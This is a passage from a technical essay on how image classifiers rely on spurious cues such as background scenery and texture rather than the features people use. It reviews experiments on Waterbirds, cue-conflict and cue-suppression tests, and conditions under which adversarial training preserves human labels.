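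A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way labelled every training image correctly, including those 56. Its average test accuracy was 97.3 per cent, with each combination of bird and scenery weighted by its share of the training data, but its accuracy on the worst combination was only 60.0 per cent. If the network could have learned only the bird function or the scenery function, 56 examples would have been far more than enough to select the bird function. It probably memorised many of the exceptions instead. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, accuracy on the worst combination was 7.1 per cent in training and 6.7 per cent in testing, so at that stage the network was following the scenery almost entirely.

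Another method minimises the error on the worst-performing combination instead of the average error. It reached 86.0 per cent accuracy on the worst combination when training was stopped after the same single pass. The exceptions contained the information needed to separate bird from scenery, but ordinary training gave them too little weight. The method requires each training image to be labelled with its combination, so somebody must already have identified the scenery as a problem.

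The Waterbirds labels also differ slightly from f_h. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports a known error in which the dataset labels three landbird species as waterbirds. A model that followed f_h perfectly would therefore score below 100 per cent, and small differences between good methods may partly reflect this error.

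### Newer vision models

More recent work tests models trained on large collections of images and captions. Such a model can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with descriptions such as "a photo of a waterbird". *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, May 2026) reports results on Waterbirds for two of these models. CLIP averaged 74.5 per cent accuracy, with 51.3 per cent on the worst combination of bird and scenery, and SigLIP 2 averaged 72.4 per cent, with 50.9 per cent on the worst. Neither model was trained on the skewed Waterbirds training set, so any reliance on scenery came from its original training.

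Zaazou and Thomas then removed every exception from the Waterbirds training and validation data, so that the scenery function agreed perfectly with the labels. To replace the missing combinations, they pasted each cut-out bird onto many random scenes and averaged the model's internal representations of the resulting images. They trained the model to produce that average for the bird in any scene, then trained a simple classifier on the skewed data. Accuracy on the worst combination exceeded 90 per cent, almost the same as when 5 per cent of the training data were exceptions. As few as 50 cut-out objects gave nearly the full benefit, and rough rectangular cut-outs also worked.

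This doesn't contradict the missing-combinations argument, because the pasted pictures contain information that the skewed data lack. Zaazou and Thomas could make them because they already knew that changing the scene doesn't change the bird's identity.

A low score on one combination doesn't prove that scenery is responsible, since the birds in it might be harder to recognise. Swapping the background behind the same bird is a better test. In November 2026, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta ran this test on two versions of CLIP and the original SigLIP in *The Margin Knows the Background*. The swaps changed the margin, the difference between a model's two highest class scores, which developers can use as a measure of confidence. Scenery can therefore matter even when the predicted label stays the same, for example if a system declines to answer whenever the margin is small.

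Sahoo and colleagues set such a system to answer about 80 per cent of the time. On Waterbirds, the share of pictures answered in the least-answered combination was 13 to 22 points below the overall share, depending on the model. Using the highest class score as the measure of confidence reduced this gap to 4 to 6 points but slightly raised the overall error rate. The improvement didn't carry over to NICO++, a collection of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, where switching to the same measure changed the gap by between +0.3 and −4.3 points and raised the error rate in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Results from Waterbirds, whose pictures are birds pasted onto scenery, may not hold for photographs in general.

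### Cut-outs leave a silhouette

Removing the animal from a picture is harder than replacing its background. Deleting every pixel of the animal can leave a hole with the animal's outline, and shape is a feature that people use. Xiao and colleagues made one set of images in which the object is a black silhouette and another in which a black rectangle covers it. The model trained on the larger nine-class set scored 55.8 per cent with the silhouette and 34.0 per cent with the rectangle. (The difference is given as about 13 points in the paper's text, but it is nearly 22 in the table of results.)

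Even the rectangle left where an object was removed can help a model classify the image. A model trained only on objects against black had no scenery to learn from, but it scored about 23 per cent on the background-only images, twice the rate of guessing. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the size of the rectangle, which indicates the size of the object. In some images, they filled the rectangle with strips of the surrounding background. They avoided using a neural network to fill it because the network might have learned to complete a damaged picture of a flower by adding an insect.

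These leaks matter when researchers delete the animal and treat the remaining accuracy as a measure of the background, because some of that accuracy comes from the animal. If they change only the scene, the animal and its outline stay intact, so the proof that the correct label is unchanged still applies.

### When people need the scenery

People also use scenery, which is a more serious difficulty. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the background may be necessary when the object is blurry or distorted. For example, people might call a dark speck a seabird over the ocean and a songbird over a garden. The scene is then in the active set of f_h, and replacing it changes the human label. OR at (0,1) is similar, because x₁ gives no reason for the label, which depends entirely on x₂.

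Defining f_h as the bird's true species instead of people's guess would not help, because two species can produce identical specks, and no function of the speck alone could be right about both. It seems better to restrict the condition to pictures in which the object alone is enough to determine the label. Developers could check this by showing people the cut-out object on a plain background and keeping only the pictures that they still label the same way. Xiao and colleagues infer that models depend on backgrounds more than people do from the fact that most ImageNet objects are recognisable, without comparing the models' answers with people's on the altered images.

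Without such a comparison, a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) tested how well two models that take images and text could identify an object with its scene visible and with the scene masked. Masking raised LLaVA's accuracy from 62 to 71 per cent, which suggests that the scene had been a distraction, but lowered InternVL's from 91 to 76 per cent. InternVL may have been relying on a misaligned feature, or on context that a person would also have needed.

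The same problem affects a result about recognising human actions. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) used videos that combine a person performing one action with the background of another. Given 400 possible actions, CLIP chose the person's action in 4.32 per cent of cases and the background's in 15.07 per cent. When the background came from a weather forecast, the figures were 3.64 and 89.09 per cent. Much of this difference probably reflects reliance on scenery, but CLIP saw only the middle frame of each video, and many actions are hard to identify without movement. People might also use a weather map to decide that someone standing and pointing is presenting a forecast, in which case f_h also depends on the map.

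## Separability of input space: shared features changed only within limits

A dog's coat and outline occupy the same pixels, so one cannot divide those pixels between f_h and f_m as one can separate an animal from its background. For such cases, Wang and colleagues offer a weaker condition, A4-2, which they call separability of input space. It allows f_m to use features that f_h also uses, but restricts the domain of f_m to a part of the input space within which changing those features never alters the human label. In their example, f_m classifies dogs and cats by texture. A developer may alter the texture only within limits, because a large enough change to the pixels is no longer a change of texture.

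### Correcting the formula

The condition as printed is

For any x ∈ X, max |f_h(z) − f_h(z)| = 0, where z ranges over dom(f_m) ∩ dom(f_h).

Both terms are f_h(z), so their difference is zero for any functions and any domain, and the formula rules nothing out. Wang and colleagues repeat the mistake when they restate the condition for a network's internal representations.

The accompanying text calls for a comparison between the changed input and the original, but replacing one f_h(z) with f_h(x) isn't quite enough. If z could be anything in dom(f_m), every input in that domain would need the same human label as every x, and f_h would have to be constant. So z should range only over the permitted versions of x, which make up the perturbation set Q(x):

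For every input x and every z in Q(x), f_h(z) = f_h(x).

Restricting dom(f_m) is one way to shrink Q(x), but using the same domain for all inputs doesn't always work. If f_m uses every pixel, no pixel has to stay fixed, so Q(x) is all of dom(f_m) for every x, and f_h must again be constant. So the limits on a change have to depend on the original picture.

### An invented example with contrast

As an invented example, suppose a grey object has brightness 200 on a background of 50, and a person sees its outline if the two brightnesses differ by more than 30. The human label is "object" if the person sees the outline and "blank" otherwise. The misaligned function uses a fine texture that covers the whole picture, and changing the texture can change any pixel's brightness by up to t in either direction.

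The worst change darkens every object pixel by t and brightens every background pixel by t, which leaves a contrast of 150 − 2t. The outline is visible only while this contrast exceeds 30, so it disappears when t reaches 60. At t = 59, the object still has brightness 141 against a background of 109. As long as t is below 60, no change of texture can alter the label of this picture, even though texture and outline occupy the same pixels.

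Other pictures have different limits:

| Picture | Object | Background | Contrast | Label is safe while |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear object | 200 | 50 | 150 | t < 60 |
| Faint object | 100 | 50 | 50 | t < 10 |
| Blank | 125 | 125 | 0 | t ≤ 15 |

Changing the blank picture risks creating an outline. Brightening the pixels inside an imaginary shape by t and darkening the rest by t produces a contrast of 2t, which becomes visible above 30. A single limit for all three pictures has to keep t below 10, a sixth of the limit for the clear object.

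### Comparing the two conditions

The earlier proof shows that separability of features implies the corrected condition, as long as the permitted changes affect only features in A(f_m, x). The converse is false, because the clear object satisfies the corrected condition at t = 50 even though the two functions share pixels.

Unlike separability of features, which depends only on the two functions, separability of input space also depends on which changes the developer permits. The developer can always satisfy it by restricting those changes enough. If Q(x) contains only x, the condition holds for any f_h and f_m, but worst-case training is then the same as ordinary training. To be useful, Q(x) has to preserve the human label and, for at least some inputs, include a version that f_m labels differently.

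For example, suppose the human labelling function f_h is x₁ AND x₂, and the model's function f_m returns x₂. They disagree only at (0,1), so the training data lack that input. Flipping x₂ at (1,1) or (1,0) changes the correct label, so the developer must not permit it there. Flipping x₂ at (0,0) is permitted because it gives (0,1), which people still label 0. But f_m labels (0,1) as 1, so adding this example rules out f_m, even though both functions depend on x₂ at (1,1) and (1,0).

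The two conditions also require a developer to know different things about people. Separability of features requires knowing which features people use, for instance that they recognise a cow by the animal and not by the grass. Separability of input space requires knowing, for each picture, how far each change can go before people give a different answer. In the contrast example, the developer would need to know the threshold of 30 and the brightness of every object and background. Someone who knew all the safe changes to a picture would already know a good deal about f_h near that picture.

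So describing what people use is still difficult under the weaker condition, but the difficulty now lies in choosing which changes to permit. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020), which tests models on large visual changes, identifies only two ways to avoid label errors completely. One is to make only changes that cannot alter the true class, which is very limiting, and the other is to have people label the results.

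### Choosing changes that people ignore

Developers usually rely on a rule of thumb, most often a bound on how much any pixel may change. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) describe how changes of different sizes affect pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, people don't notice changes of up to 8. At 16, some pictures look partly altered while others look the same, and at 32, people label many of them differently. For photographs of house numbers, the limit for unnoticeable changes is only 4.

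Addepalli and colleagues also found that high-contrast pictures keep their human label under large changes, while low-contrast pictures lose it under smaller ones, as in the invented example. They based this on inspecting altered pictures rather than surveying people. However, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) confirmed with 40 human evaluators that editing a limited number of pixels can change the label people give.

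In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) give a margin condition under which a simple bound is enough. The most accurate possible labelling must not change within the bound around any input that occurs in the data. They prove that if this condition holds and training can choose any function, training against every change within the bound still leads to a classifier with the best possible accuracy. Without the margin condition, such training may lead to a less accurate classifier.

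Suggala and colleagues instead change the definition, counting a change as adversarial only if it is within the bound and a reference classifier, such as human vision, gives the same label before and after. This builds the corrected A4-2 into the set of permitted changes. If the reference labels are the best possible, robustness and accuracy no longer conflict. But applying the definition exactly requires the reference label of every changed picture, and the developer was trying to do without those labels.

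A pixel bound can also forbid harmless changes. Brightening the whole faint picture by 100 gives an object of 200 on a background of 150. The contrast is still 50, but a limit of 10 excludes the change. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows the same problem with a photograph of a rose hip, altered in four ways, each with a maximum pixel change of 240. Noise, blur and a change of colour saturation left a recognisable rose hip. The fourth alteration turned it into something else, yet any pixel bound that allows the first three also allows the fourth.

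Their alternative depends on the direction of a change as well as its size. For each picture x, they select 50 training pictures from every other class and treat the direction from x towards each of them as unsafe. They then score a change δ by

d(x, δ) = max over x̃ of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (½‖x̃ − x‖),

where x̃ is one of the selected pictures, u is the direction from x to x̃, and ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ moves in that direction. A score of 1 means that the change has gone half of the way towards a picture of another class.

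We can apply this to the invented pictures if object and background have equal areas and the only picture from the other class is a blank one of the same average brightness. Brightening everything equally then scores zero, as it should. For the clear object, darkening the object by t and brightening the background by t scores t/37.5, so a threshold of 1 allows t up to 37.5, well below the true limit of 60. For the faint object, the threshold allows t up to 12.5, which is halfway to the blank picture. This is too far, because the contrast is then only 25 and people have already stopped seeing the outline.

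An exact version of the score replaces half the distance to x̃ with the distance at which the correct label first changes. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that changes with an exact score of up to 1 never alter the correct label. However, computing the exact score requires the true labelling function.

They tested the practical version on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with 30 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. A threshold on their score could exclude changes of class while permitting most corruptions, whereas a pixel bound strict enough to exclude changes of class also excluded many corruptions. However, their examples of a change of class replaced the entire photograph with one from another class, so the test gives little evidence about borderline changes, where people begin to doubt the label.

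Developers can also limit what kind of change is allowed rather than how much. Style transfer, which Wang and colleagues list among the common choices, gives a photograph the texture of another image while roughly preserving the photograph's layout. This is reasonable if people classify the objects by shape, but changing the texture of a leopard's coat may remove the markings people use to tell it from a cheetah.

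Frequency filtering removes some of the gradual or rapid variations in an image. *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (2017) justifies this on the grounds that most of the content of natural images is in the low and medium frequencies, so people can still recognise the objects after filtering. The paper left out MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because filtering made the digits very hard to recognise. Whether filtering changes shared features only within acceptable limits can therefore depend on the dataset.

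A neural network could also judge whether two pictures look alike to people. DreamSim, a network trained on human judgements of similarity, distinguished safe from unsafe changes about as well as the score from Muthukumar and colleagues, who point out that such networks are vulnerable to adversarial changes. Addepalli and colleagues tried a similar measure. Its standard version couldn't distinguish changes that keep the human label from changes that alter it, but a version based on an adversarially trained network could. They think finding a measure that matches human perception is as hard as building a network that reproduces people's labels.

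### The dog and the dolphin

When neither condition holds and a permitted change gives a dog the body of a dolphin, worst-case training would still label the result "dog" and penalise a model for predicting any other label. Wang and colleagues conclude that human-aligned learning "will not be worth discussion" in such cases.

This is right about the technique the paper discusses, which copies the old label onto the changed picture, but it seems too strong as a claim about human-aligned learning in general. The paper assumes that f_h labels every input, so a picture that has clearly become a dolphin still has a correct label, and a person can provide it. In the AND example, suppose the developer flips x₂ at all three training inputs and asks a person to label each result. These changes meet neither condition, but the new labels are all correct, and the one for (0,1) rules out f_m.

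A picture that is half dog and half dolphin is harder, because people may disagree or decline to answer. Addepalli and colleagues want a model to keep its answer where the human label stays the same and change it where the human label changes, but they set no requirement where people cannot assign a label. The labellers in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* could also answer that it was unclear what an image showed. Developers could instead record the proportion of people who say "dog" and train the model towards that number, such as 0.6, rather than 1. The definitions of f_h and its active set would then need revising, since they assume a single definite label for every input.

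The main obstacle is that worst-case training generates new pictures throughout, and Addepalli and colleagues note that people cannot label them while the network trains. For changes that may alter the human label, they instead train towards a weighted average of the model's predictions for the original picture and for a more heavily altered version. For example, if the model gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.3 on a version that looks partly like a deer, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 produce a target of 0.78. Averaging raised accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures to 80.2 per cent, from 79.3 per cent with the original prediction alone.

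This method uses the model's own prediction in place of a person's, which is risky if the model follows f_m. A model that has learned to classify by colour would label a blue triangle a circle, so averaging in that prediction would move the target away from the correct label.

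## Texture and shape as a case of overlap

In ordinary photographs, an object's texture and its outline usually indicate the same class. A network could therefore label most photographs correctly from textures such as fur, feathers or bark alone. Texture satisfies separability of input space, the weaker of the two conditions, only if someone can change it without changing the shape people see. Researchers have tried to do this for years, but they disagree about what the resulting images contain.

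### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, asked whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects by shape. CNNs process small groups of neighbouring pixels and combine the results over many layers. One reason for doubt was the accuracy of a restricted CNN that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and could not relate distant patches. The correct ImageNet class, out of 1,000, was still among its top five predictions for 70.0 per cent of photographs. So a function that ignores an object's overall shape can often agree with people's labels.

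Geirhos and colleagues separated the two cues with style transfer, which adjusts an image until its features in a trained network match the layout of one picture and the overall feature statistics of another. They combined 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds with 48 texture pictures, covering 16 classes such as cat, elephant, bottle and clock. The texture pictures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur for animals, and often showed many copies of the object side by side for man-made objects.

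This produced 1,280 pictures, of which 80 were excluded from the analysis because their shape and texture came from the same class. The other 1,200 combine shapes and textures that don't occur together in ordinary photographs. For a cat with elephant skin, f_h returns "cat" and a texture function returns "elephant".

Ten people saw each picture for about a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The standard measure of the result is the shape bias:

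shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t),

where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape's class and n_t the number that match the texture's class. Answers that match neither don't count.

People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. The four networks scored far lower, with 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues told another group of people to ignore shape and name the texture, but these participants still mostly chose the shape.

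### Where models stand now

Those four networks date from 2012 to 2015, and many later models use shape more. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models, which connect an image network to a language model and answer questions in words. When the models chose from a list of classes, their shape bias ranged from 52.9 to 73.8 per cent. When they described the picture freely, most scores fell in almost the same range, but one was 38.2 per cent. CLIP, the image network inside many of these systems, scored about 60 per cent on its own.

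Gavrikov and colleagues used an automated search for prompt wording to vary one model's shape bias between 49 and 72 per cent, with little effect on its accuracy. Prompts pushed models towards texture more easily than towards shape. Gavrikov and colleagues note that people are also hard to redirect, since the group told to ignore shape still had a shape bias of about 70 per cent.

The image networks inside these systems passed on information about both cues, but the language model usually assigned nearly all its confidence to one class. In 70.7 per cent of cases, the second choice of one model, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, wasn't the class of the competing cue. The systems in this study are several generations old, so its figures don't describe the latest systems.

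Some models have reached the human level on this test. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) used text-to-image models as classifiers by choosing the class description that best accounted for each picture. The shape bias was 99 per cent for Imagen, 93 for Stable Diffusion and 92 for Parti, while individual people ranged from 92 to 99. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also found that generative models had a stronger shape bias than standard CNNs, but the bias varied greatly between kinds of object.

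*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) reported that standard image classifiers still mostly followed texture on a new set of pictures whose texture and shape conflict, while models that had also learned from language relied markedly more on shape.

### Texture covered most of the picture

All these scores depend on the assumption that each picture sets one class's shape against another's texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that style transfer copied colour and pieces of local shape along with the texture, and that it spread the texture over the background while the shape stayed in one part of the picture. The icons that people clicked were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

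The background matters a great deal. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested a standard ResNet-50 on the original pictures, changing only the background or the object's size. The table gives the shape bias they measured. The last three columns, calculated from their figures, show how the network labelled all the pictures, including those the shape bias leaves out. All numbers are percentages.

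| Change to the picture | Shape bias | Shape's class | Texture's class | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 14 | 52 | 34 |
| Landscape as background | 55.2 | 32 | 26 | 41 |
| White background | 66.3 | 44 | 22 | 34 |
| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7 | 50 | 7 | 43 |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1 | 38 | 5 | 57 |

Shrinking the object moves the same network from a strong texture bias to a strong shape bias without retraining. Wolff and Wolff explain this effect by geometry. Doubling an object's width doubles the length of its outline but quadruples the area its texture covers, so shrinking the object weakens the texture more than the shape.

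*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) gradually faded out the background and found that every model's shape bias rose as the surrounding texture disappeared. But a white background also gives the object a crisp outline, so the masked pictures may favour shape, just as the originals may favour texture.

Wolff and Wolff also trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on simple shapes, textures and coloured circles. When the features covered similar numbers of pixels, the network had no general preference for shape, texture or colour. It relied more on features that covered more pixels, varied less and predicted the label more reliably. The effect of pixel count fits the earlier finding by Hermann and colleagues that a network relied more on a circle when the circle was larger relative to a square.

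### People often could not name the texture

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested whether the original pictures contain two recognisable cues. They asked 88 people to identify shapes in some pictures and textures in others, and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the cue-conflict pictures, kappa was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture.

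Low agreement on texture weakens the comparison with people, because someone who sees a cat covered in a pattern they can't identify will answer "cat" whether or not they generally prefer shape. People may also have difficulty naming textures on request because they can't identify the patterns. A network may still use texture, since f_m may depend on patterns that people can't name.

Kim and colleagues also found that the texture and shape cues were not fully separate. The ranking of classes by how well networks recognised their shapes in style-transferred pictures mainly matched the ranking for edge drawings, which contain local contours. If style transfer preserved shape as a whole, the ranking should have matched the one for silhouettes instead. The ranking for texture was also related to performance on pictures of pure shape, although the two should have been unrelated.

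They also object to the ratio itself. A model that names the shape in 8 per cent of pictures and the texture in 2 per cent has a shape bias of 80 per cent, and so does one that names the shape in 80 per cent and the texture in 20. In Wolff and Wolff's results, for example, the shape bias rose slightly when the object shrank from 50 to 25 per cent of its size, but the network recognised the shape in only 38 per cent of pictures, down from 50.

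Kim and colleagues therefore built a new set of 6,000 pictures covering 20 classes. People recognise half of the classes mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and the other half mainly by texture, such as brain coral. Agreement was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. Their measure, sensitivity, is the average of 1/r over the pictures, where r is the correct class's rank among all the model's classes. A picture scores 1 if the model ranks the correct class first and 0.25 if it ranks it fourth. They compute sensitivity separately for shape and texture, and define texture preference as the texture score divided by the sum of the two.

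ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on these pictures, compared with 0.77 on the original ones. The separate scores also help when a model simply gets worse. As Kim and colleagues stored networks' numbers less and less precisely, the networks became less accurate. Their preference for shape grew on the original test, but the new scores for shape and texture both fell.

A preference of 0.49 means ResNet-50 identified the two kinds of cue about equally well. It doesn't show which cue the network would follow if they conflicted. The shape and texture pictures also come from different classes, so the balance depends partly on which classes Kim and colleagues selected. If people recognise brain coral by its texture, a model that does the same is following f_h.

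### Taking one cue away

Burgert and colleagues avoid conflicting cues altogether. They start with ordinary photographs, weaken one kind of feature and measure how much accuracy remains. This is cue suppression. They used 800 photographs from 16 classes and four alterations:

- For global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- For local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid.
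- For texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations but keeps strong edges.
- For colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Twenty people took the same test, except that they chose from an alphabetical list of class names instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy after each alteration as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

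| | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend heavily on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. They also conclude that better training reduces the dependence on local shape. CLIP's results were close to people's. Some newer CNNs, including EfficientNet (24 per cent) and MobileNetV3 (22 per cent), depended on local shape as much as the standard ResNet-50.

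The figures of 80 and 28 per cent are less comparable than they look, because the alterations differ in strength. By the paper's own measures, a nearly identical filter left about 52 per cent of the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left about 18 per cent of the shape. The larger drop in accuracy therefore came from the alteration that removed more of its cue. A stronger filter would have removed more texture but also damaged the shape.

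Shuffling also creates new edges where the pieces meet. To test their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the lines from a shuffled picture onto the unshuffled original. With an 8 by 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50 to 54 per cent, while shuffling reduced it to 7 per cent. The lines therefore account for a good part of the loss from shuffling, but not all of it. The lines had less effect on ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, which scored 91 per cent with the lines and 35 per cent after shuffling.

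Comparing networks with people partly avoids the problem of unequal alterations, because both were tested on the same pictures. Removing texture reduced people's accuracy by 2 per cent and the standard ResNet-50's by about 20 per cent. Disrupting local shape reduced people's accuracy by 24 per cent and the network's by 72 per cent. The network therefore depended on both cues more than people did, and the texture result is still consistent with the kind of human-machine difference Geirhos and colleagues described. Some of the network's extra loss may have occurred because filtered and shuffled pictures differ from those it was trained on.

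### Why the tests can disagree about one network

Cue conflict and cue suppression can give opposite impressions of the same network. Suppose a network gives 3 points to the class whose texture it detects and 2 points to the class whose shape it detects, then chooses the class with the most points. It labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant" by 3 points to 2, so its shape bias is zero. But with all the texture removed from an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" still gets 2 points and every other class gets none, so the network classifies the image correctly. It would also do so if the shape were removed instead.

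Shape and texture are each sufficient for labelling an ordinary photograph, just as Bob's sex and hometown were each sufficient for his college admission. Suppressing a cue tests whether the network can label an image without it, while putting the cues in conflict tests which one determines the label. This difference may explain why CLIP's results were close to people's under suppression even though a larger version had a shape bias of only about 60 per cent.

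The main designs measure different things:

| Design | Pictures | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict (Geirhos and colleagues) | One class's shape with another's texture | Which cue wins |
| Cue suppression (Burgert and colleagues) | Photographs with one cue weakened | Whether the remaining cues are enough |
| Isolated cues (Kim and colleagues) | Shape or texture in as pure a form as possible | How well a model recognises each cue |
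| Training from scratch (Wolff and Wolff) | Simple drawings with several features that predict the label | Which features a new network learns to follow |

Cue conflict is the most direct test of whether a model follows f_h or f_m, because the two functions give different labels only when the cues conflict. A model that passes a suppression test may still follow f_m on every picture where they do.

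### Gratings and dots

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that the original cue-conflict pictures gave texture an unfair advantage because it also covered the background, and that cue suppression removes neither cue completely, so networks can use what remains. Kayyam instead trained networks from scratch on 28-by-28-pixel images in which every square had a striped texture and every circle a dotted one. Either cue was enough to solve the task, as with the red triangles and blue circles. The texture covered only the object, and the background was neutral.

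All the networks were almost perfectly accurate when shape and texture agreed. When Kayyam swapped the textures, accuracy scored by shape fell sharply because the networks classified by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so in this experiment the conflict and suppression tests both showed that the networks relied more on texture.

Kayyam attributes the texture bias to the structure of CNNs, which process small neighbourhoods first and discard some information about position. The experiment only partly supports this. A multilayer perceptron, which has no convolutions and treats no pixels as neighbours, also did better with texture alone. A CNN with sparser internal activity relied more on shape, which shows that structure can matter. But the improvement didn't carry over to textured versions of the MNIST and FashionMNIST datasets.

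The small pictures may also favour texture. A square 14 pixels wide covers 196 pixels, and only 52 of them lie on its edge. In the texture-only test, the pattern fills the whole image, so the networks get even more of it than in training. Wolff and Wolff found no preference when features covered similar numbers of pixels, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Testing Kayyam's networks with thick outlines and small patches of texture would help show whether they prefer texture because it covers more pixels.

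### Shading on three-dimensional objects

Filling a silhouette with a texture keeps the texture off the background but also removes the shading that shows an object's depth. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, avoided this by using 3D computer models of 100 objects from ten classes. They rendered each object with a white surface from 12 directions, then multiplied the brightness of each pixel by the matching pixel in one of 100 texture pictures. This gave the object a new surface while keeping its shading. In a second version, they filled the flat silhouette with the same texture.

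They tested three ResNet-50s, each trained differently, and two transformers, a type of network that can relate distant parts of an image. All five networks chose the shape's class more often than the texture's when the pictures had shading, and four did when the shading was absent. On average, shading raised the share of pictures that the networks classified by shape from 35 to 46 per cent and lowered the share they classified by texture from 27 to 19 per cent. The standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 56 per cent without shading and 69 per cent with it, both far above its 22 per cent on the original cue-conflict pictures.

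People still did much better. When asked to name the shape, they were right in 87 per cent of cases without shading and 92 per cent with it. The tasks differed because nobody told the networks which cue to use, but that difference cannot explain the whole gap. Even if every answer that matched the texture had counted as correct, no network would have reached the human score on the pictures without shading.

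People and networks also seem to use shading differently. Shading made no difference to people's accuracy when they saw an object from a familiar angle (95 per cent with or without it). From unusual angles, it raised their accuracy from 85 to 94 per cent, presumably because it helped them work out the object's form. Shading helped the networks more at familiar angles (12 points) than at unusual ones (8 points). Cutler and colleagues infer that networks treat shading as another surface pattern instead of using it to judge depth. If so, people use the same variation in brightness as a cue to shape, while networks use it as something like texture.

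A network can have information about shape and still give it little weight. One of the transformers, ViT, classified 62 per cent of the shaded pictures by shape. After Cutler and colleagues retrained only its final layer on pictures where texture didn't help, the figure rose to 97.7 per cent. But all the pictures came from the same 100 objects, so the result is weak evidence about shapes the network wasn't trained on.

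### When local shape becomes texture

Much of the dispute comes from different definitions of texture. The table compares four of them, including one from *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*. For that paper, Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022) built a system that extracts shape, texture and color separately.

| | Texture | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | A region whose statistics are the same throughout | All contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form |
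| Burgert and colleagues | Repeated patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail | The outline of the whole and of its parts, and their arrangement |
| Kim and colleagues | A pattern that repeats within patches of different sizes | Structure that doesn't repeat, in the whole or in its parts |
| Ge and colleagues | Greyscale patches from inside the object | The outline filled with estimated depth |

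Geirhos and colleagues treat a dog's eye as a contour, while Burgert and colleagues treat it as local shape. In Ge and colleagues' system, the eye counts as texture if it falls within a patch taken from inside the dog. If a network recognises dogs by their eyes, wherever the eyes appear, researchers who agree about everything the network does can still disagree about whether it uses shape.

Whether something counts as a shape or a texture also depends on scale. Geirhos and colleagues observe that a single bottle is a shape, while many bottles side by side form a texture. Their bottle textures were pictures of many bottles, so a network that answered "bottle" may have recognised the shapes of the individual bottles.

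Suppose an image 224 pixels wide shows rows of bottles, each 25 pixels wide. Cutting it into a 3 by 3 grid gives pieces about 75 pixels wide, each with room for three bottles side by side. Shuffling the pieces leaves an image that still looks like rows of bottles, so at this scale the bottles are texture. Cutting the image into pieces 10 pixels wide would split every bottle, and shuffling those pieces would destroy the bottles' shapes. A single bottle 150 pixels wide would lose its shape with either piece size.

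No fixed number of pixels therefore separates local shape from texture. A small shape becomes part of a texture when it repeats and the area examined is large enough to hold several copies. In a smaller area, it is still a shape. Researchers who test for texture should state the size of the area, because a result at one size may not hold at another.

People and networks may also disagree about which textures are alike. Style transfer defines texture by the internal statistics of a trained CNN. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) asked people to pick the odd one out among similar textures and compared their answers with the internal representations of four networks. The answers matched the representations of the three transformers but not those of the CNN. The study included only one CNN, but the result casts doubt on whether matching a CNN's statistics produces what people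 would call the same texture.

Kayyam's disagreement with Burgert and colleagues is therefore partly about words. In the abstract of *Position*, Kayyam attributes most evidence of shape bias to local fragments rather than to the structure of the whole object. Burgert and colleagues also find that CNNs depend on small pieces, but they call them local shape.

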